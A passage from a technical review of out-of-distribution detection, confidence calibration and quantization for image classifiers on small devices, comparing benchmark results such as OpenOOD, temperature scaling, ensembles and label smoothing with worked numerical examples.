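where y is the right class of a familiar image x, x′ is an unfamiliar image, K is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With three classes, the part in brackets is about 1.10 when each class gets a probability of one third, and 2.40 for the probabilities in the pet example. The finished network can then use MSP at no extra cost.

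| Detector | Extra work for each input | What the device stores besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Almost none | Nothing |
| ODIN | A backward pass and a second forward pass | Two settings |
| Energy | Almost none | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to every class average | Class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | A search through stored examples | Features of training examples |
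| ReAct | Capping the features | One limit |
| ASH | Finding the largest activations | The share to remove |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | Almost none | Nothing |

All of these except MSP and energy also need some data to prepare them, beyond what an engineer uses to set the threshold.

### The OpenOOD tests

For years, researchers tested their detectors on such different datasets that the results were hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had tuned their methods on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing.

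OpenOOD v1.5, from 2023, tested about 40 methods in the same way. Its familiar images come from four collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K is the full set of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-200 has 200 of them.

| Familiar images | Near-OOD collections | Far-OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
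| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants and animals), textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by what the images show. Because ImageNet's classes are so varied, they grouped the datasets for the ImageNet tests by how difficult they were for detectors. The lower near-OOD scores on ImageNet therefore result partly from the definition of "near".

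The updated OpenOOD benchmark also includes separate unfamiliar images for tuning. The CIFAR tests use 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test, and the ImageNet tests use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. For methods such as outlier exposure, the benchmark provides training images whose classes do not overlap with those in the test. These classes overlapped in the previous version of OpenOOD, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

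The researchers removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the collection of places because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They trained each method three times on the smaller collections, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. For ImageNet-1K, they mainly used a pretrained ResNet-50, which has 50 layers.

### No single winner

These are some of the AUROC results, in percent, from OpenOOD v1.5:

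| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

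ASH beat MSP by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images but trailed it by about 12 points on both CIFAR-10 groups. The type of network does not fully explain the reversal. The ImageNet-200 tests used a ResNet-18, as the CIFAR-10 tests did, yet ASH scored 93.9% on far-OOD images and MSP 90.1%. The images or the training probably matter more, though the tests don't show which.

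Zhang and colleagues partly blame the lack of a clear winner on the inconsistent tests researchers had used to develop their methods. Because no method clearly wins, an engineer can't choose a detector from a leaderboard unless the leaderboard's images and network resemble the device's own. Complicated methods had only a small advantage on near-OOD ImageNet images, where ASH beat MSP by about 2 points.

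Outlier exposure helped most when its training images resembled the test images. On CIFAR-100 it had the best near-OOD score, 88.3%, and its training images were similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD collections. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD images it scored 89.0%, slightly worse than plain MSP.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of familiar images during training, improved detection with less computation. Training a network with AugMix, which blends several altered copies with the original, raised ASH's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best score in the 2023 tests. AugMix adds nothing to the finished network, so it also suits small devices.

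### The same network with a different training recipe

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) show how much a detector's performance can depend on how the network was trained. They compared two pretrained versions of ResNet-50 with the same structure but different training recipes. Averaged over five unfamiliar collections, the AUROC of the energy score fell from 83.6% on one version to 52.5% on the other, which is close to guessing. ReAct fell from 86.9% to 54.3%, even though they chose its best setting using the test images. MSP fell only from 81.1% to 77.5%.

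Distance scores held up better. Lee and Kang tested Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method that scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance, and its result rose from 84.9% to 87.6% between the same two networks. The scaling made a large difference, since the plain Mahalanobis score had been among the worst detectors on ImageNet in OpenOOD.

They also propose a score called VarRatio, which uses the same stored statistics:

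S(x) = log min d_c − log Var(d_c),

where Var is the variance of the distances to all the classes. A familiar input should be close to one class and far from most others, so its distances vary widely. Distances of 6, 20 and 25 give a score of about −2.4, while distances of 6, 7 and 8 give 2.2, although the nearest class is equally far away in both cases.

VarRatio had the highest average AUROC of 11 detectors on both benchmarks Lee and Kang used. Across 11 ImageNet networks, it averaged 89.1%, compared with 87.3% for Mahalanobis++, 82.0% for MSP and 75.8% for energy. But on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, MSP scored higher than VarRatio, 78.1% to 76.5%. The newer methods are better on average, but three years after OpenOOD v1.5, still no detector did best on every test.

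*A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), OpenOOD's public leaderboard, ranks methods separately on each of its six benchmarks. It covers more than 35 methods and combinations of them, and researchers can submit new entries. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a detector based on the ranking of classes, reports the best near-OOD results when the familiar images come from Tiny ImageNet. On far-OOD images, it was among the top three methods on two of three collections.

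### When changed images count as familiar

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, a detector should also accept changed images of familiar classes. The test adds 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur, images of ImageNet classes in other styles, and new photographs that other researchers gathered for the same classes. The unfamiliar images stay the same.

On ImageNet-1K, adding changed images of known classes to the test lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. Roughly half of the familiar images in the test were changed, so MSP's AUROC for separating changed images from near-OOD images must have been slightly below 50%. On average, MSP's confidence was no higher for changed images of known classes than for images of new classes.

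MOS, which sorts images into broad groups and then into classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix training with SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class.

The network's accuracy on all familiar images fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the test included the changed ones, which means it classified only about a third of those correctly. A detector that accepts all the changed images would therefore accept many that the network misclassifies. A high full-spectrum score is most useful when the network is accurate on blurred and poorly lit images, which is worth checking first.

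### Detectors that learn the test collection

Researchers tune the settings of some detectors on examples of unfamiliar images, and usually test those detectors on other images from the same collections. Lee and Kang suspected that a detector could pass this test by learning to recognise a particular collection, such as house numbers, rather than unfamiliar images in general.

Each detector was fitted twice. The first version could use half of the collection its test images came from, but never the test images. The second could use only the remaining collections. Both versions used the same familiar images, so any difference in results came from using part of the test collection.

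A simple linear detector that could use all of a network's features did much worse when it had not seen the test collection. On ImageNet, its AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, well below the 80.8% that VarRatio achieved without any unfamiliar examples, and the linear detector's FPR95 rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the features of a test collection t are on average a distance ‖Δ‖ from those of familiar images, after scaling by the usual variation. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the average direction of the other unfamiliar collections. The separation a linear detector loses when it has not seen t is then

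‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ).

If the distance is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the predicted loss is 0.2. If the distance is the same but the cosine is 0.4, the test collection lies in a very different direction from the others and the predicted loss is 1.2. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs to the detector, the predicted loss had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured loss.

The loss was much smaller when the detector was given an input's distances to the classes without the class names. House numbers may lie near one set of classes and textures near another, and the detector can't learn that difference without the names. The number of adjustable parameters in the detector mattered less.

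Choosing a single setting on OpenOOD's validation images barely inflated the results, so this common practice seems safe. An engineer who fits anything more complicated needs to test it on a completely held-out collection.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports an average AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for nearest neighbours and 88.3% for an ensemble of five networks. But Ray trained the final stage on 5,000 pictures of house numbers, and the test included more than 21,000 others. The lead might be smaller on a dataset that was not used in training.

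Ray's comparison of two versions of the same method is more convincing, because both were tested on the house numbers. Adding a training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster improved classification accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 93.7%. The drop is small, but it is a reason to retest detection after any change that makes a network more accurate.

### Vision-language models and medical images

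A vision-language model compares a photograph with written labels, so an engineer can add new class names without retraining it. The NegLabel detector uses this by adding a list of "negative" labels for things the device should not recognise. With a(x, t) for the exponential of the similarity between image x and label t divided by 0.01, the share of similarity on familiar labels is

s(x) = Σ a(x, familiar) / [Σ a(x, familiar) + Σ a(x, negative)].

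A low share means the image is probably unfamiliar. If a photograph of a horse has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.32 to the negative label "horse", and the other labels contribute almost nothing, its share is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. Without "horse" or a similar label on the list, the share could be close to 1.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested eight such models on its 655 difficult images. Given only the names of the familiar classes, the models accepted an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar images, even with the best detector for each model. Using a list of 5,000 negative labels from a general dictionary lowered this to 74.6%. Asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each familiar class lowered it to 58.6%, and using the correct names of the unfamiliar classes lowered it to 13.8%.

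Labels closely related to the familiar ones worked better because many of the images show a breed or species that resembles an ImageNet class. The dictionary method chose labels far from all the familiar ones, so it often missed these images. Even the smallest of the eight models has about 150 million parameters, too many for a microcontroller.

Ordinary classifiers performed similarly poorly, accepting between 64.4% and 80.2% of the images even with the best of 21 detectors for each network. ResNet-50 performed worst, and a network with 6.7 billion parameters performed best. The gap is modest for such a large difference in size, so a larger network alone does not solve the problem.

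*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides medical tests with the same four kinds of images as OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. In its test with microscope images of tissue, one part of a collection is familiar, two count as changed but still familiar, and six others are near-OOD. One far-OOD collection has 29,675 small images cut from 15 slides with a stain that highlights regions inside the cell nucleus. Another has 212 images of breast tissue from fine-needle samples.

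These groups reflect the choices a laboratory faces better than photographs of animals would. A slide from another scanner may still yield a usable diagnosis, while a slide with the wrong stain may not. Results on ordinary photographs may therefore be a poor guide to results on slides.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar collections

A test can also give wrong results because some of its "unfamiliar" images show familiar classes. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, which found that more than half of the images in some popular collections contained objects from the familiar classes. The test counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image.

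Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of the images in a supposedly unfamiliar test set show familiar objects, the measured FPR95 is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 95%, or about 39%. Even a perfect detector of new classes would score about 24%. These mislabeled images can also change which method looks best, because wrongly rejecting familiar objects lowers a detector's measured FPR95.

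Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this. They checked its 5,879 images by hand, and OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO among its near-OOD collections. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,802 images, which come from ImageNet's larger parent collection and were also inspected.

Cleaner collections can be easier than their creators seem to have intended. On EVA02-L, a large and accurate network, the best detector accepted 16.9% of the NINCO images and 18.8% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but 65.0% of those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, whose images come from ImageNet itself, suggests that pictures from another source may differ in style as well as content, which could give a detector an extra clue.

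Two annotators examined each of 2,597 ImageNet validation images that a relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. They used reverse image searches and a language model's descriptions to help identify the contents, and a third annotator joined them to resolve disagreements. They judged that 655 images were outside ImageNet's classes, 962 did show an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a fish that was labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

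The small number of images makes the results uncertain by up to about 4 percentage points either way. A more important limitation is that the images are unusually confusing, because people had once accepted all of them as examples of familiar classes. A pet app would probably receive more photos of toasters and fewer of rare fish, so its error rate could be far lower than 65%.

Some older test collections contain visible traces of resizing, which a detector can detect without recognizing the objects. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so it is unfairly hard for that network and for MSP. Zhang and colleagues left these collections out of OpenOOD v1.5.

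### A trained class mistaken for a new one

Balachandran's document test, described earlier, had a different fault. Its training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be new. The detector switched off different parts of a network, measured how its features changed, and compared the changes with those for training documents.

Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. The first replaced memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, and raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 93.6% without any retraining. The second trained 20 new networks, each with one of four classes left out. The AUROC was 91.1% for memos, 89.1% for forms, 88.8% for résumés and 81.8% for scientific documents. The complicated detector had no advantage on the corrected test, since a plain Mahalanobis distance scored 93.7% on memos.

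Balachandran proposes a check for leaked classes that does not require retraining. Because the network has already learned a leaked class, a classifier given the labels separates it almost perfectly, while every detector without labels does badly. A new class that is merely difficult is usually hard for both. In a trial with deliberate leaks, the check detected 18 of 20 and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean tests.

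It then flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Balachandran considers this pair difficult rather than leaked. Published benchmarks such as OpenOOD therefore seem free of this fault. The risk is greater for a company that builds its own test by relabelling one of its classes as unfamiliar.

### What the tests leave out for small devices

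Most of these tests use networks too large for a microcontroller, but a few include networks designed for phones. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the same detectors on ResNet-50 and a MobileNet, using five collections of unfamiliar images. MSP's average AUROC fell from 82.0% on ResNet-50 to 73.3% on the MobileNet, and the share of unfamiliar images it accepted rose from 58.0% to 78.1%. ASH's AUROC fell less, from 86.5% to 82.9%, and that of nearest neighbours fell by less than 2 points.

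MSP trailed ASH by 4.5 points on ResNet-50 and by 9.5 points on MobileNet, so the choice of detector mattered more on the smaller network. One comparison is not enough to conclude that this holds for small networks in general, and the two networks differ in design as well as size.

Wang and colleagues' own detector, ClaFR, reached 83.6% on MobileNet. ClaFR finds the main directions in the weights of the network's last layer and measures how much of an input's feature vector lies along them, which is usually more for familiar inputs. It needs no training examples, which makes it attractive for small devices, but its lead over ASH was less than 1 point.

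Lee and Kang's results also include MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 72.0% on it, its lowest among their 11 networks. VarRatio recovered much of the loss, reaching 81.5% by applying a better formula to the same stored statistics.

These experiments don't show how the detectors behave after quantization. OpenOOD v1.5 has no quantized or pruned networks, and Lee and Kang computed their distances with 64-bit numbers on a graphics card. Low precision could affect some detectors more than others. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies small errors in features that normally vary little. If such a feature has a variance of 0.0001 and is at its average value, an error of 0.02 adds 4 to the distance. Quantization also clips very large activations, much as ReAct does on purpose, so it might help some detectors.

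Zhang and colleagues also timed the detectors on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, using batches of 200 images. MSP and ReAct added little time, while ASH and nearest neighbours could take orders of magnitude longer than the fastest methods. A small device usually handles one input at a time on a very different chip, so the detectors could rank differently for speed there. The researchers discussed memory only in general terms, and noted that very few papers on detection consider either running time or memory use.

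## Experiments on calibration under familiar and changed conditions

An engineer can usually remove most of a network's overconfidence on familiar inputs by dividing its logits by one well-chosen number before putting the network on a device. This correction often fails when the inputs change, and the methods that work better then tend to need several networks or several runs.

### Temperature scaling

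In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of image and document classifiers. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, a much older 5-layer design, had 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

To explain overconfidence, the researchers point out that a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and that a larger network has more capacity to do so. They also found higher calibration error in networks trained with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they did not claim to have proved what causes overconfidence.

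To correct a trained network, they recommended temperature scaling, which, as described earlier, divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

confidence = max softmax(z / T),

where z is the list of logits. If T is 2, the pet app's logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The confidence in "dog" falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and the answer is still "dog". A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. To choose T, the engineer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and finds the value that gives the lowest NLL.

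| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 1.9% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling lets every class's logit influence every other class, which takes about 10,000 adjustable numbers for CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.5%. Matrix scaling can also change the network's answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes them.

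Finding the temperature takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and the engineer does it only once. The device then needs one extra division per class, which the engineer can avoid by dividing the last layer's weights and constants by T in advance. If a program outputs only probabilities, the engineer can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. With T = 2, this means taking the square roots of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 and rescaling them, which again gives 0.74 for "dog".

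Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With three or more classes, it can, but mainly when the confidences were already close. For example, logits of 5, 3 and −5 give a confidence of 0.88, and logits of 5, 2.2 and 2.2 give 0.89. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.73 and 0.67, which reverses their order. The failure AUROC therefore usually stays about the same.

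The method can also make calibration worse if the engineer has too few examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network gets all of them right, the best temperature is zero, which would make it completely confident in every answer. They suggest not letting the temperature fall below 1. This works for an overconfident network, but it would prevent the engineer from correcting an underconfident one.

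### Newer networks on familiar images

The 2017 results suggested that networks might become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image networks from 16 families. Some of the most accurate networks were also among the best calibrated, particularly MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Neither design relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters in a ResNet.

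Larger networks within most families still had slightly higher calibration error on clean images. The amount of training data seemed to matter less. Minderer and colleagues pretrained versions of one ResNet on datasets of 1.3 million to 300 million images, and their ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.8% and 1.9%. They concluded that a network's design strongly affects its calibration.

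In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three more recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt's poor calibration was easy to fix.

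The advantage of transformers did not extend to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. An engineer therefore can't predict a network's calibration from its age, size or ImageNet results, and has to measure it on the images the device will handle.

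### Averaging several predictions

A deep ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that uses five networks by default. Every network has the same design and trains on all the data, but starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. They also tried giving each network its own random sample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but the results got worse.

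Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. Suppose three networks look at a foggy photograph:

| | Dog | Cat | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Network 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Network 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Each network's confidence is at least 0.80, but the ensemble's is only 0.61. If all three networks gave "dog" a probability of 0.94 on a clear photograph, the average would also be 0.94. Temperature scaling cannot distinguish these two cases, because it divides the logits for both photographs by the same number.

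Monte Carlo dropout, the single-network alternative mentioned earlier, adapts ordinary dropout, which switches off random units only during training to help prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* how to estimate uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training and averaging the probabilities from several runs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe this as an ensemble whose members share their weights. Another version needs less computation because it applies dropout only just before the last layer, so the device has to repeat only that layer.

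| Method | Stored networks | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 pass |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 samples | 1 | 5 passes |
| Last-layer dropout, 5 samples | 1 | 1 pass and 4 repeats of the last layer |

### When images get steadily worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on inputs increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. The corruptions didn't change the correct labels, so they could measure accuracy and calibration on all 80 corrupted versions. They chose the temperature using only clean images, as an engineer would before releasing a device.

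For every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE over the corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
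| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on these images, but much of its benefit disappeared under strong corruption. The ensemble performed best. Disagreement between its members is a more likely explanation than its larger total number of weights alone, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption. About five members gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles were slightly better.

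Temperature scaling made calibration worse in an experiment on advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones. The median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it. The ensemble was no better than the unscaled network, at 10.0%, and Monte Carlo dropout did best, at 8.5%.

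Results on handwritten digits were also a poor guide to larger tasks. The method that did best on rotated and shifted digits, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, was one the researchers found hard to get working on ImageNet. This is a reason for caution about small-device studies that test only on digits.

### Newer networks on worse images

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than in older networks. Larger models in most families were better calibrated under strong corruption, the opposite of the effect of size on clean images. If this also holds for much smaller networks, a compact network could look well calibrated in the laboratory but lose more of its calibration in the field than a larger one. The study did not focus on networks for small devices, so this is only a possibility.

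Hekler and colleagues found that as corruption increased, the three recent designs became less accurate, but their ECE also fell. Corruption usually makes confidence too high relative to accuracy, and these networks had started with confidence that was too low, so the two errors partly cancelled.

Correcting a network's underconfidence on clean images can make it overconfident on corrupted ones. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and on 70% of corrupted images with an average confidence of 68%. A temperature that raises its clean confidence to 86% might raise its confidence on corrupted images to 78%, which is 8 points too high instead of 2 points too low. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on EVA, raising its ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

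This pattern seems to come from training on huge collections of similar images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on skin photographs and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. An engineer with a specialised medical dataset should therefore expect the older pattern of growing overconfidence.

The studies differ on whether good calibration on clean images predicts good calibration on changed ones. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting a network and found that it usually didn't, while Minderer and colleagues compared different designs and found that it did. Both can be right, because fitting a temperature to clean images doesn't change the network's features, but a different design may produce features that change less in fog. The underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested are an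 exception to the pattern across designs, since they were calibrated worse than older networks on clean images but often better on changed ones.

### Corrections during training

Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence while the network is learning. It replaces the usual target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others with

target = (1 − α) × y + α / K,

where y is the usual target, K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target is about 0.933 for the right class and 0.033 for each of the others. Raising the confidence above 0.933 then increases the training loss. The finished network needs one copy and one pass, like an ordinary network.

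Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing worked about as well as temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 15.0% to 2.4%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 2.1%. On ImageNet, label smoothing lowered ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 2.2%.

Label smoothing has a drawback for engineers who plan to distil a large network (the teacher) into a small one (the student). In one test on handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the teacher's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59%, but the student's error rate rose from 0.74% to 0.91%. Smoothing pushes all examples of a class into a tight cluster, which removes much of the information about how closely each example resembles other classes. Distillation relies on that information, so it is better to train the teacher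 without label smoothing.

Huang and colleagues list many conflicting reports about whether corrections during training work, and note that these corrections can reduce accuracy. The corrections also require retraining the network, which is a lot of extra work if it is already in use. Temperature scaling avoids both problems, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Changes in real data

Artificial blur may not resemble how images change when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses eight tasks with more realistic changes, including new scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. The 420 networks trained for the study include some MobileNets, but the main results average over several designs, so they do not show how well the small networks did.

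Under changed conditions and without any correction after training, the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks came from combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. On two of those tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. When the researchers also applied a correction after training, no special training method was consistently better than the ordinary one.

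For single networks, the most reliable approach was to include some irrelevant images when fitting the temperature. The researchers used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, and this improved calibration under changed conditions even for mammograms and tissue slides. The method adds no computation on the device. However, it worsened calibration on familiar images in several tasks, probably because images with no right answer raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every input.

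Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and changed images. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked best under changed conditions, while fitting one temperature to the average worked better on familiar images. Adding the texture photographs often made ensembles worse. Methods that help individually may do harm when combined, so engineers should test the combination.

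Corrections fitted only to clean images may still get better. *TrustMix* (2026) introduces one and tests it on four network designs at the highest level of corruption, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The correction had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, in every case, but other methods sometimes had a lower NLL.

### What a clean test result promises

If a network has an ECE of 2% on a large clean test set, an engineer can expect similar calibration on new inputs from the same source, but not necessarily with a dirty lens, a different camera or a new clinic. The engineer also cannot tell from this result whether the network will become overconfident under such changes, since some recent networks stay underconfident on changed images.

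This difference can change whether the device should answer. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 10 and passing the input to a person costs 1, so the device answers whenever its confidence is above 0.9. If the network is well calibrated, an answer just above the threshold has an expected cost of about 1. If fog makes the network overconfident by 13 percentage points at that level, about 23% of those answers are wrong, and each has an expected cost of about 2.3. Passing those inputs to a person would cost less, but the device still answers because its confidence is above 0.9.

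When two networks are both reasonably well calibrated, accuracy may matter more than the remaining difference in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared a network whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower with one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower, and let both withhold doubtful answers. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the networks withheld more than about 70% of their answers.

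Before release, an engineer can blur or darken labelled test images and measure ECE at each strength, which at least shows how quickly calibration deteriorates. A labelled sample from the field is better evidence. If a network is right about 80% of the time, 400 labelled inputs give an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of 2 percentage points. Comparing that estimate with the network's average confidence would easily reveal an overall gap of 13 points.

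## Compression experiments on image models

Rounding an image network to 8 bits usually leaves its accuracy almost unchanged, but its confidence can shift in either direction. At 4 bits, small transformers became much worse at flagging unfamiliar images. Results on pruning conflict, partly because researchers removed different amounts of the network and retrained what was left in different ways.

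### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Rounding errors change an answer when they give a different class the highest logit. If the top two logits are 2.1 and 2.0, an error of just over 0.1 in the gap between them is enough, whereas if they are 5 and 2, the error must be more than 3. Low-confidence answers are therefore the most likely to change.

Xia and colleagues saw this pattern when they kept activations at 8 bits and reduced the precision of several networks' weights step by step from 8 bits to 4. At first, mainly low-confidence answers changed. Confident answers began to change only as precision fell further, and the error rate then rose faster.

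Rounding can change many answers with little loss of accuracy, because many low-confidence answers were already wrong. Suppose rounding changes 100 of a well-calibrated network's answers, each with a confidence of 0.4. About 40 of those answers were right and are now wrong. If 25 of the other 60 become right, the network has only about 15 fewer right answers.

In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues counted such changes in networks converted with TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, Google's and Apple's tools for putting networks on phones. The 16-bit CoreML version of a network that identified animals in wildlife photographs gave a different answer from the original on 216 pictures from new cameras, but its accuracy was exactly the same.

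Across all the networks and tools, compression altered more answers on images with changed conditions, such as fog, than on clean images in 82% of comparisons. For example, the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version of a small digit classifier changed 14 of 10,000 answers on clean images and 542 when the digits were in fog. This is consistent with compression changing answers when the top two classes are close, since fog tends to bring them closer together.

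The margin between the top two probabilities was the best of four simple indicators of which answers would change after compression. It takes almost no computation, so a device could withhold answers with a small margin. This would miss some changed answers. In one CIFAR-10 network, about a fifth of them had a confidence of at least 0.8. Adding the affected inputs to the training data did not help overall, because other answers changed instead. Quantization-aware training was more effective.

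### Why overconfidence can protect accuracy

If compression mainly changes low-confidence answers, accuracy falls least when nearly all of those answers were already wrong. Suppose an overconfident network is right on 30% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.5. Changing 100 of them puts about 30 right answers at risk, compared with 50 in a calibrated network. An overconfident network's right answers also tend to have very high confidence, which makes them hard to change.

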